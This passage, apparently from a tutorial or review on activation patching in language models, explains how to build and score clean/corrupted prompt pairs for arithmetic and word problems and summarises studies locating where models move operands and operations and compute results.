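Some imbalance in the answers is unavoidable in operation pairs, because the sum of two positive numbers is always larger than their difference. In the seven one-digit number pairs that suit "buys" and "eats", every answer above 5 is a sum and every answer below 5 is a difference. A head that raises the logits of large numbers in response to "buys" would therefore look like a head that carries addition. To tell the two apart, the experimenter can check whether patching the head in the problem with 5 and 3 raises the logit of 8 more than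 the logits of 7 and 9.

### Holding out pairs and templates

An experimenter who ranks hundreds of heads and keeps the best few will pick some that scored well by luck, so the final scores should come from new prompts. In *Failure by Interference* (2025), Rai, Moran and colleagues studied how models choose the number of closing brackets in a line of code. For each of four tasks, they generated 350 prompts for ranking components, 150 for development and 150 for the final test.

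The prompts within each task differ only in a number from 100 to 999, so this test doesn't cover new wording, and it may not fully cover new numbers. If the researchers drew the numbers independently, about a third of the test prompts would also be among the 350 used for ranking. The overlap is worse for word problems with only seven usable number pairs, because a random split of thousands of prompts will put all seven on both sides. The experimenter should hold out some number pairs and some templates entirely.

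Setting the criteria for success before the final test also helps. Kadu and colleagues set two criteria before their final test of one connection in GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit. The test used 24 new prompts, and the results met both criteria in all eight templates.

### Using templates from a benchmark

A few homemade templates cover a narrow range of problems. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made 100 templates from test problems in GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems, and generated 50 problems from each. Their checks would suit any new template. They confirmed that the fixed text contained none of the original values, and that the original values met the template's conditions and gave the original answer when put back. They also read ten random problems per template and reviewed any problem that fewer than two models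 solved.

One of these templates, which Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print in full, is about a cook who peels a shrimps a minute and then sautés them in batches of b, with each batch taking t minutes. The question is how long n shrimps take:

answer = n / a + (n / b) × t

Both divisions must give whole numbers. The template allows 12 values for a (4 to 15), seven for b (20 to 50 in steps of five) and 15 for n (60 to 200 in steps of ten). That makes 1,260 combinations, but only 131 meet the condition.

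Such conditions make minimal edits harder. With n = 90, a = 6, b = 30 and t = 10, the answer is 15 + 30 = 45. Changing a to 7 is not allowed because 90 is not divisible by 7. The allowed replacements are 5, 9, 10 and 15, which give answers of 48, 40, 39 and 36. All four work in Llama 3. In a model that splits numbers into digits, no edit of a alone gives a usable pair for the ordinary logit difference. Changing a to 10 or 15 adds a token and shifts the rest of the prompt, and changing it to 5 or 9 gives an answer that begins with the same digit as 45.

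### Problems that need written working

GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and many models can't solve them without writing out the steps (chain of thought). The first three rows of the next table come from Kurtulush (2026), *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, which measured the difference this makes in three models. The other rows come from *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), which compares 29 models. Their median accuracy was 25.9% when forced to answer directly and 91.9% when they wrote out their working.

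| Model | Correct without working | Correct with working |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.1% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 39.9% | 93.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.8% | 94.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 55.5% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 68.7% | 96.8% |

Asking a model for a direct answer may not stop it from writing out its steps. Llama 3.1 70B solved 54.1% of the problems when the researchers asked for a direct answer but only 33.8% when they forced one, probably because it often wrote some steps when only asked. A patching prompt should therefore end immediately before the answer.

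The usual patching score is based on a single next token, so an experimenter has to find a suitable token in a multi-step problem. The simplest solution is to keep only problems the model can solve directly, without written working. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, did this for part of their study of Llama 3.3 70B, which left 1,200 problems from 75 of the 100 GSM-Symbolic templates. The remaining problems are likely to have fewer steps, since Kurtulush found that accuracy without written working fell steadily as the number of steps increased.

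Another approach is to include prewritten working steps in the prompt and score the next token at a chosen point. Nguyen and colleagues did this with logic puzzles, giving the two runs solutions of equal length. They first measured the confidence of four models in each token of a correct solution. Most tokens followed almost automatically from the format, so the researchers patched at the few kinds of token where confidence was often low, such as the choice of the next rule.

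In the shrimp problem, the prepared working could end with "Peeling takes 90 /". The next token should then be 6 in the clean prompt and 5 in the corrupted one, so the score tests whether the model finds the right operand. If the working continues to "90 / 6 =", the score tests the division instead. But the 6 then appears in both the question and the working, so the two prompts differ in two places, and the model can do the division without using the question.

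Qu and Gomes paired GSM-Symbolic problems with versions from GSM-P1, a companion set in which an extra clause requires one more operation. To keep the lengths equal, they padded the simpler problem with a clause that requires no calculation. They then gave both prompts the same written solution, which was correct for the simpler problem but lacked a step needed for the harder one.

Solutions in GSM8K's format mark the final answer with four hash signs before it. The probability of that marker shows whether the model treats the solution as complete, and because the score uses a single token, it doesn't depend on how many tokens the answer has. The researchers copied the model's state at the last token of the solution from the run on the simpler problem into the run on the harder one, then measured how much more likely the marker became.

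A separate experiment replaced the states of the whole question and let the model write its own solution before scoring the final answer. This is closer to normal use, but every patch requires generating a full solution. The two runs may also produce different working, so their token positions may not correspond after the question.

The padded pairs have equal length, but words at the same position in the two clauses don't have matching roles. This didn't affect Qu and Gomes's patches, which replaced either the whole question or one state at the end of identical working. But it would make a map of single positions inside the clause hard to interpret.

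### What an accuracy filter removes

Qu and Gomes kept a patching pair only if the model solved both problems with written working. This left 3,763 pairs from 87 templates.

For models that answer directly, the same rule can remove nearly all pairs. If a model solves a quarter of the problems and its results on the two prompts are independent, it gets both right in only 6% of pairs. In practice, a model often gets both versions of a problem right or both wrong, so more pairs remain, but at most a quarter.

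The filter also limits the conclusion to problems the model can solve. These may be easier or more familiar than the rest, and the model may use other components on problems it gets wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

Each filled-in problem needs its own test, because a model that solves one version of a template may fail another. Mirzadeh and colleagues divided their problems into 50 sets that differed only in names and numbers. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst. Random sampling can also miss the hardest versions. When Mondorf and colleagues searched systematically for difficult values, accuracy fell by up to five times as much as with randomly chosen values.

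Datta and colleagues could not sensibly require correct answers, because they wanted to explain why models fail at counting letters, and most models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. They scored each prompt by taking the logit of the correct count and subtracting the average logit of the two strongest wrong answers. They kept a pair if the clean prompt's score was above 0 and more than 0.5 higher than the corrupted prompt's score. Both scores used the clean prompt's correct answer.

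A prompt can pass this filter even if the model answers it incorrectly. Suppose the logits of 1, 2 and 3 are 15, 14 and 10, and the correct count is 2. The score is 14 − (15 + 10)/2 = 1.5, although the model answers "1". The filter only requires the correct count's logit to exceed the average of the other two.

Mo and colleagues built sets of four drug names: one real, two half-invented and one wholly invented. They kept only sets with equal token lengths in which the probability of the target answer was more than 0.1 higher for the real name than for the wholly invented one. They had ten sets for each of 653 drugs. If they applied the filters to all 6,530 sets, only 2.6% survived.

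| Study | Condition for keeping a pair or problem | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and Gomes, direct answers | Correct answer | 1,200 problems, 75 templates |
| Qu and Gomes, written working | Correct answers to both problems | 3,763 pairs, 87 templates |
| Datta and colleagues | Clean score above 0, gap above 0.5 | Averages over 1,000 or 100 samples |
| Mo and colleagues | Equal token lengths, probability gap above 0.1 | 168 sets, 56 affixes |

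An affix here is the part of a drug name that marks its class, such as "-cillin". The 168 sets average only three per affix, so they represent far fewer than 168 independent cases. The filter guarantees a gap only between the real name and the fully invented one. Many of the patches used a half-invented name as the clean prompt, and for those pairs the gap could be much smaller.

Reporting how many pairs each step removes would make such losses visible. Datta and colleagues don't report how many pairs they had before filtering, so readers can't tell whether the remaining pairs are typical.

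### When the gap is nearly zero

The patching effect is the change in score divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, so a tiny gap can make an ordinary change look very large. In this invented example, the same patch raises the logit difference by 0.5 in four pairs.

| Clean | Corrupted | Gap | Patched | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | −2.00 | 6.00 | −1.50 | 0.08 |
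| 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 10.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.05 | −0.05 | 1.55 | −10.00 |

One such pair can distort an experiment's results. If 99 pairs each have an effect of 0.083 and one has an effect of 10, the average is 0.18, more than double the typical value.

Requiring correct answers doesn't guarantee a large enough gap between the logit differences on the two prompts. A model with a logit difference of 0.02 on the clean prompt and −0.03 on the corrupted one gets both right, but the gap is only 0.05. The experimenter needs a minimum gap as well. With Datta and colleagues' minimum of 0.5, a patch that adds 0.5 to the logit difference can't have an effect above 1.

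This minimum is especially important because of how they average effects. They weight each effect by its absolute size, so that many small effects don't dilute a strong one. For the 100 pairs above, the weighted average would be 5.5.

A safer method is to add up the changes and the gaps before dividing:

overall effect = sum of (patched − corrupted) / sum of (clean − corrupted)

For the same 100 pairs, this gives 50 / 594.05 = 0.084. Pairs with a small gap then have little effect on the result. Another option is to report the raw change without dividing. Zhang and Nanda do this when they score patches by probability, as do Mo and colleagues. A small gap can't inflate a raw change, but raw changes are harder to compare between models whose logits differ in scale.

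Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so the analysis is worth repeating with a few others. In another part of their study, Mo and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 to identify drugs whose names had no reliable influence on the model. They also tried other thresholds, and the overall pattern was stable from 0.05 to 0.20.

### Control patches

The simplest control is to copy a state from a run back into the same run. Every logit should stay the same, apart from rounding. If the logits change, the program may be saving the state at one point in the layer and inserting it at another. The section on alignment describes a complementary test, which checks that patching before the first difference has no effect.

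Showing what a successful patch transferred is harder. Tai (2026) points out in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* that restoring the answer with a clean state doesn't by itself show that the state carried the restored content. A different state inserted at the same place might have worked just as well, so the experimenter has to test states from other sources too.

With word problems, a well-chosen source can separate the effect of copying the operation from the effect of copying the result. Suppose the patch goes into "Emma has 5 apples. She eats 3 apples", whose answer is 2. The table shows which answer each source should favour if the copied state carries only the operation or only the result.

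| Source of the state | If it carries the operation | If it carries the result |
|---|---|---|
| Emma has 5 apples and buys 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Grace has 4 pears and buys 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Grace has 9 pears and eats 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Random vector of similar size | No particular answer | No particular answer |

With the usual clean source, both explanations predict 8, so the experimenter can't tell them apart. A source problem in which Grace buys pears can separate them, as long as the experimenter records the logits of both 8 and 9. A source problem in which she eats pears is a useful control for the operation, because it changes the person, fruit and numbers but should leave the answer at 2. If the random vector also raises the logit of 8, the patch may work mainly by disrupting the subtraction.

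Dura and colleagues found that unrelated sources can have a real effect, so the comparison should be between effect sizes. Subtracting the unrelated source's effect gives an estimate of how much of the effect depends on the particular problem.

### Swapping the two prompts

The experimenter can also treat "eats" as clean and "buys" as corrupted. This reverses the sign of every logit difference. If C, K and P are the original clean, corrupted and patched values, with the patch now copying a state from the "eats" run into the "buys" run, the new effect is

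(−P − (−C)) / (−K − (−C)) = (C − P) / (C − K)

This is the score for noising the original pair, so swapping the labels adds no new information if an experimenter has already patched in both directions. An experimenter who has patched in only one direction should also patch in the other, because each direction can miss heads that the other finds.

### Uncertainty over templates

Pairs from the same template are not independent, because they share their wording and a peculiarity of one sentence can affect thousands of them in the same way. If the conclusion is about word problems in general, a confidence interval that treats every pair as an independent observation will be much too narrow.

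Suppose the average effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.2, and between pairs within a template with a standard deviation of 0.3. For k templates with m pairs each, the standard error of the overall average is

√(0.2² / k + 0.3² / (k × m))

Eight templates with 5,000 pairs each, as in Bertolazzi and colleagues' study of error detection, would give a standard error of 0.071. Treating the 40,000 pairs as independent would give 0.002 instead. A set of 100 templates with ten pairs each would give 0.022, less than a third of 0.071, with a fortieth of the pairs.

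Qu and Gomes average the results within each template and then across templates, so that a template with many surviving pairs doesn't dominate. They calculate a 95% interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set from the original templates, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting averages.

The same reasoning applies when an experimenter samples several answers from each pair. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses five pairs of unfinished rhymes, with 20 continuations of each. In one pair, a line ends in "bliss" in one rhyme and "joy" in the other. Resampling by pair gives a strongest effect of 0.48 in Qwen3 4B, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.72, and 0.73 in Qwen3 14B, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.97. The effect may be larger in the larger model, but the intervals overlap widely.

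Even these intervals may be too narrow, because a bootstrap tends to understate uncertainty when it resamples only a few units. With five or eight templates, the experimenter should also show the result for each template separately.

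## What do pairs with different numbers show?

Stolfo and colleagues established the method for number pairs in 2023, when they changed only the operands to find the parts of GPT-J that carry the result of a calculation. They repeated the main experiments on Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a LLaMA model further trained on arithmetic.

The prompts were arithmetic questions without a story. Each of the four operations had six templates, from "How much is n1 plus n2?" to "n1 + n2 =". With 50 pairs for each template and operation, there were 1,200 pairs for GPT-J.

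### Three places with large effects

The researchers scored patches by probability instead of logit difference. Let r be the clean answer and r′ the corrupted answer. P is a probability in the corrupted run, and P* is the same probability in the patched run. The score, which they call the indirect effect, is

indirect effect = ½ × [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ]

The first term grows when the patch makes the clean answer more likely, and the second grows when it makes the corrupted answer less likely. If P(r) rises from 0.02 to 0.06 and P(r′) falls from 0.60 to 0.30, the terms are 2 and 1, and the effect is 1.5. The effect has no fixed value for full restoration, and dividing by a very small P(r) exaggerates the peaks, as Zhang and Nanda noted when they repeated the arithmetic experiment.

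In GPT-J, the effect was large in three places: the first MLP layer at the operands, the attention blocks of layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and the MLP layers around layer 20 at the last token. The effect at the operands is expected, since those are the tokens that differ. The other two effects suggest that attention moves information about the operands to the last token, where the MLPs compute the result. But the operands and the result change together in these pairs, so the late MLPs might only be passing on information about the operands.

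### Pairs with equal results

To tell these explanations apart, Stolfo and colleagues built result-preserving pairs, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, which both equal 32. Patching a component that carries only the result should have little effect, because its state should be nearly the same in both prompts, whereas a component that carries an operand still has a different state in each.

They then calculated how much of the total effect came from the MLPs in the second half of the model at the last token:

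share = sum of log(effect + 1) over these MLPs / the same sum over all MLPs at all tokens

| Model | Number of operands | Share, results unconstrained | Share, results equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 2 | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2 | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 2 | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat | 2 | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 3 | 13.5% | 6.7% |
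| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned | 3 | 24.7% | 13.6% |

With two operands, the share fell by a factor of 4.5 to 9. The first MLP layer at the operands kept its large effect. At the last token, the attention effect had much the same shape across layers in both experiments and peaked at layer 13. The strongest MLPs at that token shifted from layers 19 and 20 to layers 14 to 18. The researchers concluded that attention carries the operands and that the MLPs at layers 19 and 20 add information about the result.

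With three operands, the share only halved. Before fine-tuning, Pythia solved 0.9% of these problems, so that row is weak evidence of how a model calculates. The fine-tuned version solved 39.7%. Its share may have fallen less because two problems can have the same final result but different intermediate ones. For example, 2 × 3 + 4 and 5 × 1 + 5 both equal 10, but the first step gives 6 in one and 5 in the other. An MLP that carries the result of the first step would still have an effect.

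### What the score measures when the results are equal

When r and r′ are the same number, both terms of the formula describe the same probability. Let x be the patched probability divided by the unpatched one, P*(r) / P(r). The first term is then x − 1 and the second is 1/x − 1, so

indirect effect = ½ × (x + 1/x − 2) = (x − 1)² / (2x)

The next table compares this with a pair whose results differ. Its values are for a hypothetical patch that multiplies the clean answer's probability by x and divides the corrupted answer's probability by x, which makes the ordinary score x − 1.

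| x | Effect, results equal | Effect, results different |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.05 | −0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.006 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.05 | 9 |

When both problems in a pair have the same result, the score is never negative, and halving that result's probability counts the same as doubling it. The score therefore measures how much a patch disturbs the answer, but not whether the patch helped or harmed.

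A large effect will usually mean that the patch made the right answer less likely. If the model already gives that answer a probability of 0.6, a patch can raise it by a factor of at most 1.67, which gives an effect of 0.13, while lowering it to 0.06 gives an effect of 4.05. We should also expect patches at the operands to lower the probability. Replacing the 14 in 14 + 18 with 25 pushes the model towards 43, so 32 becomes less likely, even though it is the answer to both original problems.

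When the results are equal, the score squares changes in probability, so small changes add little to it. A 10% rise in probability counts for only 0.005, compared with 0.1 when the results differ. This can distort each component's share. If one component changes the probabilities by a factor of 10 and another by a factor of 2, the second component's share is 23% when the results differ but 12% when they are equal. Part of the fall in the late MLPs' share could therefore come from the formula.

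Two further results make it unlikely that the formula explains everything. Stolfo and colleagues repeated the GPT-J experiment with changes in log probability, which don't shrink small effects in this way. They report the same locations and conclusions, but don't report the shares. For pairs with equal results, they also checked how often a patch changed the number GPT-J ranked first. Changes from a wrong answer to the right one peaked at the MLPs in layers 19 and 20, while changes from right to wrong peaked in layers 14 to 17. The score doesn't show the direction of these changes, which favours the view that layers 19 and 20 carry the result.

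That second check needs problems the model gets wrong. GPT-J solved 67.8% of the questions overall but only 40.8% of the division questions, and the researchers mention no accuracy filter. If they had kept only pairs in which the model solved both problems, every unpatched prediction would have been correct, leaving no errors for a patch to fix.

### What else stays constant

Two problems with the same result also share every property of that result, including its size, its last digit and whether it is even. An MLP layer that represents only that the result is between 30 and 40 would therefore lose its effect in a result-preserving pair, just as a layer that represents the exact number 32 would.

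Trained models do contain components of this kind. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used the same formula on prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They found the same broad layout, in which a few attention heads copy information to the last position, and middle and late MLPs affect the answer there. They then patched individual MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B. One neuron, for example, is highly active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to a range of operands, a digit pattern or the remainder after division by some number. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple rules like these, and found that many neurons with small individual effects together produce the right answer.

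The late MLPs may together determine the result even if no single layer represents it as one number. To test for partial information, an experimenter could use pairs whose results differ but share one property. For example, 32 and 42 have the same last digit, while 32 and 34 have the same tens digit and are both even. If patching a component has an effect in the second kind of pair but not in the first, the component probably carries the last digit.

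Requiring both problems to have the same result also restricts the operands, especially in multiplication. The only whole-number products equal to 77 are 7 × 11, 11 × 7, 1 × 77 and 77 × 1. If the clean problem is 7 × 11, one of its three possible partners is the swap, 11 × 7. With that partner, patching can't detect a component that registers which numbers occur but ignores their order. In addition, 31 ordered pairs of positive whole numbers sum to 32, so the experimenter can avoid swaps without losing much variety.

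The size of the patch also matters. Suppose an experimenter replaces the entire residual stream at the last token after information about both operands has reached it, but before the model has added them. The corrupted run now has 25 and 7 instead of 14 and 18, and it still computes 32. The effect is zero, just as it would be if the stream already contained the sum. This is less of a problem when patching a single MLP's output, because the rest of the stream still holds the corrupted operands. Result-preserving pairs are therefore better for identifying single MLPs that carry the result than for showing when the whole stream contains it.

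*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows how much equal answers can hide. Merin gave Qwen2.5 7B problems that first define b as the sum or difference of two digits, then ask for k + b or k − b. For example, one problem might have k = 1 and b = 5, and the other k = 2 and b = 4, so both answers are 6. If the model carries b alone towards the end of the prompt, copying that state from the second problem into the first should change the answer to 1 + 4 = 5.

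Merin replaced the whole state at all five positions between the equation for b and the token just before the answer. The model gave the predicted answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the operand. But the problems in each pair had the same answer, so if the intermediate states had contained the finished answer, 6, copying it would have changed nothing. Merin therefore repeated the test on pairs with the same k and different answers, and the patch produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs. Most of this effect came from the equals sign, the last of the five positions. The model may weakly represent the answer there, or b together with k, which the pairs with equal answers could not have revealed.

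### Retrieving a number without calculating

The late MLPs might matter whenever a model has to output a number, even without arithmetic. Stolfo and colleagues tested this with a retrieval task whose answer is already in the prompt, such as "Paul has 6 apples and 5 pears. How many pears does Paul have?" The two prompts in each pair differed only in the object in the question. GPT-J solved 86.7% of these problems, and the share of the late MLPs at the last token was 8.7%, compared with 40.2% for arithmetic. On factual questions, such as which country has Paris as its capital, their share was 4.2%.

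The low retrieval share is evidence that the MLPs do more than output a number. But the comparison changes the kind of pair as well as the task. A closer control would keep the question about pears and change 5 to 7, so that the retrieved number varies as the operands do in the arithmetic pairs.

The researchers also compared individual dimensions of the MLP output at layer 19, which they call neurons. The neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' study instead lie inside the MLP. For each task, the researchers ranked all 4,096 output dimensions by effect and took the top 400.

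| Tasks compared | Overlap of the top 400 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits and in number words | 50% |
| Arithmetic and number retrieval | 22% to 23% |
| Arithmetic and facts | 9% to 10% |
| Two random rankings | 9.8% |

Arithmetic therefore shares more dimensions with retrieval than expected by chance, but far fewer than two forms of arithmetic share with each other. The researchers note that the comparison ignores effect size, so a dimension that barely makes the top 400 counts as much as the strongest one.

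### When the operands reach the last token

Later studies tested the proposed division between attention and MLPs more directly. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked how little communication between tokens Llama 3 8B needs for problems such as A + B + C. For the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's state with its average over prompts that had the same token there but random numbers elsewhere. The state at a number could then contain information about that number but not about the others. In the next two layers, the last token could attend to all the others, and after that only to itself and the start-of-text token.

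The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. Llama 3 8B can therefore do nearly all of this mental arithmetic at the last token, once two layers have moved the numbers there. GPT-J, the main model in the 2023 study, needed eight layers of transfer, and its restricted version kept only 64.7% of the correct answers on two-number addition.

Yan found the same boundary in Llama 3 8B by patching between additions with different sums. Up to layer 16, copying the residual stream at the last token never transferred the clean sum, while copying it at all the other tokens did so about 99% of the time. From layer 17 on, the results reversed. Removing all attention from layer 18 on left at least 99.9% of the answers correct, so the MLPs could finish the calculation without further attention. Mamidanna and colleagues count layers from 0 and Yan counts from 1, so both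 studies place the last necessary transfer in the same layer. The copied state could contain the two operands for later MLPs to add, so Yan's patches don't show that the sum exists at that point.

In GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 44 layers, the result seems to appear well after the operands arrive. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) changed one operand at a time, as in 78 + 62 and 78 + 93, and patched the attention output at the last token. They conclude that attention in layers 12 to 19 brings the input to that token. They also applied the model's output layer to its intermediate states to see which tokens it would predict. The correct answer emerged as early as layer 26 for smaller sums but only around layers 35 to 40 for larger ones, which may mean that the model handles easy and hard sums differently.

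The answer can be easy to read from a component that did not produce it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes a circuit for sums of three numbers in which the output of the MLP at layer 31 points most strongly towards the answer, but that MLP has little or no causal effect of its own. The output of the MLP at layer 20 barely points towards the answer, yet setting it to zero lowers accuracy from 100% to 73.7%.

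### Number pairs from word problems

The restricted version of Llama 3 8B almost always fails when the same sum is presented as a story. It solved every problem of the form "The sum of A and B is" that the full model could solve. When the problem was to find the total after John has A cookies and Jane has B cookies, it solved only 0.5%, while the full model solved 99.8%. For a similar subtraction story, it solved 2%. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that understanding the text requires additional components. The model may first copy each number to a later word, such as "cookies", which the restrictions prevent, but they did not test this. Either way, findings about how numbers move through bare equations can't be assumed to hold for word problems.

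Qu and Gomes made number pairs from real word problems by taking two versions of the same GSM-Symbolic template. In one experiment, they used 333 pairs from 50 templates, had Llama 3.3 70B answer directly, and patched only the position just before the answer. The effect of patching the full residual stream rose from 0.12 at layer 39 to 0.48 at layer 40. Patching the attention output alone had an effect of 0.32 at layer 40 and none in the layers immediately after, while patching the MLPs had almost no effect until much later layers. In another experiment, they patched the whole question and let the model write out its working. The effect fell from 0.62 to 0.26 at layer 40, which suggests that by then the model had already taken most of the information it needed from the question.

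These results extend the 2023 account's claims about attention to problems with several steps. The next table compares the layers at which information about the operands reaches the end of the prompt in different models. The layer numbers can differ by one because the studies don't all count layers the same way.

| Model | Layers in the model | Problems | Where the operands reach the end |
|---|---|---|---|
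| GPT-J | 28 | Arithmetic questions | 11 to 18 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 44 | "Please calculate" | 12 to 19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | Sums of two or three numbers | 15 to 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | GSM-Symbolic word problems | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | Two-step problems with letters | Up to 23 |

The last row comes from Merin, who found that patching an operand's own token still changed the answer in 40% to 70% of pairs after layer 22, but in at most 2% after layer 23. Attention brings the numbers to the end in all five models, but at widely varying depths.

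Qu and Gomes's pairs are less controlled than pairs of bare sums. Names are also slots in their templates, so the two versions may differ in names as well as operands, although Qu and Gomes describe them as differing only in operands. Their score also uses the probability of only one of the two answers, so a patch that only disrupts the calculation can look like a successful transfer.

The other half of the account, that late MLPs carry the result, has weaker support in word problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) applied the 2023 formula to one-step word problems in three Llama 3 models and found a compact set of late MLP neurons that affect the answer in word problems, equations and code. In Llama 3 8B, however, the search covered only the last token from layer 16 onwards, because a classifier could first read the answer there. It could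 not have found neurons that help compute the answer at earlier tokens.

Neither study used pairs that preserve the result, but two useful kinds are possible with word problems. In the shrimp problem, peeling 90 shrimps took 15 minutes and sautéing them in three batches took 30, for a total of 45. Sautéing two batches of 45 for 15 minutes each also takes 30 minutes, so this change preserves both intermediate times and the total. Peeling 5 shrimps a minute and sautéing three batches of 30 for 9 minutes each gives 18 + 27 = 45, which preserves only the total. A component that has an effect in the second kind of pair but not in the first is likely to carry an intermediate time.

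## What do pairs with the same numbers and a different operation show?

Number pairs keep the operation fixed, so they can't show how a model decides from a story whether to add or subtract. Cheng and colleagues used operation pairs to study this. They wanted to know why models fail at so many word problems when they answer without writing out their steps. The models might misread the problem, or read it correctly but get the arithmetic wrong.

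The researchers first used GSM8K to test arithmetic separately from the ability to set up the right expression. In one problem, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. One version asked only for the value of 12 × (50/60). Another replaced the numbers with letters, so the correct answer was x × (y/60) and required no arithmetic. Without written working, Llama 3 8B gave a correct expression for 45.7% of the problems with letters and Qwen2.5 32B for 76.8%, far above their accuracy on the ordinary problems. Writing out the working raised accuracy by an average of 62.8 percentage points across four models on the ordinary problems, but by only 6.7 points on the version with letters. Most of the failures therefore seem to be arithmetic errors.

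Separate prompts can't show that a model goes through both steps when it answers an ordinary problem, so Cheng and colleagues used patching to test this.

### Two kinds of pair, two sets of layers

The researchers had a language model write 150 templates for each of eight expressions. Four of the expressions were x + y, x − y, x × y and x ÷ y, and the other four combined three numbers, as in x + y − z. The templates came in sets of two or four that had nearly the same story but different operations. The researchers filled the 1,200 templates with 30 English first names and integers up to 50 to get 3,600 problems.

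The two problems in each operation pair had the same numbers but different operations, as in the "buys" and "eats" problem with 5 and 3. The number pairs changed only the numbers, for example from 5 and 3 to 11 and 7. For both kinds, the researchers patched the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time.

In Llama 3 8B, the effects of patching attention and the residual stream rose from about layer 13 with the operation pairs, and at layers 15 and 16 with the number pairs. The MLP effect peaked at layer 18 with the number pairs. Cheng and colleagues conclude that attention brings the operation to the last position at layers 13 and 14 and the numbers at layers 15 and 16, and that the MLPs start calculating at layer 18. They call this sequence "abstract-then-compute".

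They found the same order by applying the model's output layer to its intermediate states. Tokens such as "+" and "add" gained strength at layers 13 and 14, before the operands and the answer. This kind of reading needs support from patching, because a model may not use information that researchers can read from its states. Merin found a clear example in Qwen2.5 7B, with prompts asking for the capital of the country that a given city is in. From layer 12 on, a simple classifier could identify the country from the state at the last token 92% to 100% of the time. Yet replacing that whole state had no effect on the answer at any layer tested up to layer 20.

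The Qwen models showed the same sequence as Llama, but later.

| Model | Layers in the model | Operation reaches the last position | Calculation starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 13 to 14 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 18 to 20 | 22 to 23 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 29 to 32 | 36 |

Information about the operation arrives a little over 40% of the way through Llama's layers and 60% to 70% of the way through the Qwen models' layers. For problems with two operations, the researchers report results only for the Qwen models, because Llama 3 8B solved just 16.5% of these problems.

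It also adds to the experiments on bare arithmetic by Mamidanna and colleagues, in which Llama 3 8B needed only layers 15 and 16 to move the numbers to the last token. Those experiments could not have shown when the operation moves, because the researchers averaged each token's state over prompts with the same operators, and those averages could already contain the operation. In the unrestricted model, however, blocking the last token's attention at layer 13 also lowered accuracy on A − B + C and A − B − C. They did not explain why, but it would make sense if information about the operators arrives at that layer.

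### Moving an operation into another problem

With an operation pair, a patch that restores the answer 8 may have transferred either the instruction to add or the finished sum. Cheng and colleagues separated these possibilities by patching between problems that differ in both operation and numbers, which they call cross-prompt patching. They copied states from a problem that requires 5 + 3 into a run on one that requires 11 − 7.

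Changing two things at once helps here, because the researchers recorded the probability of a third answer as well. Each combination of operation and numbers has its own result:

| What the copied state transfers | What the patched run calculates | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the operation nor the numbers | 11 − 7 | 4 |
| The operation only | 11 + 7 | 18 |
| The numbers only | 5 − 3 | 2 |
| Both, or the finished result | 5 + 3 | 8 |

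Suppose the experimenter overwrites the last position after layer 14. The heads in layers 15 and 16 then fetch the numbers from earlier positions, which still hold 11 and 7. If the copied state contains the instruction to add, the model should answer 18. If the experimenter overwrites the position after layer 16 instead, the copied state already includes 5 and 3, so the model should answer 8.

This is largely what happened. The probability of 18 began to rise with states from layer 13, peaked at layer 14 and fell at layer 15. The probability of 8 rose from layer 13 and levelled off by layer 18, while the probability of 4 fell. Other combinations of operations gave similar curves. Both Qwen models did too, at their own layers.

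The rise of 18 is the most informative of these results. Neither prompt contains 18 or has it as its answer, so the patch can't have worked by copying a number. The model must have combined something from one problem with the numbers from the other, unless the copied state merely favoured large numbers. In that case, 17 and 19 should rise about as much as 18, so recording them would distinguish the two explanations.

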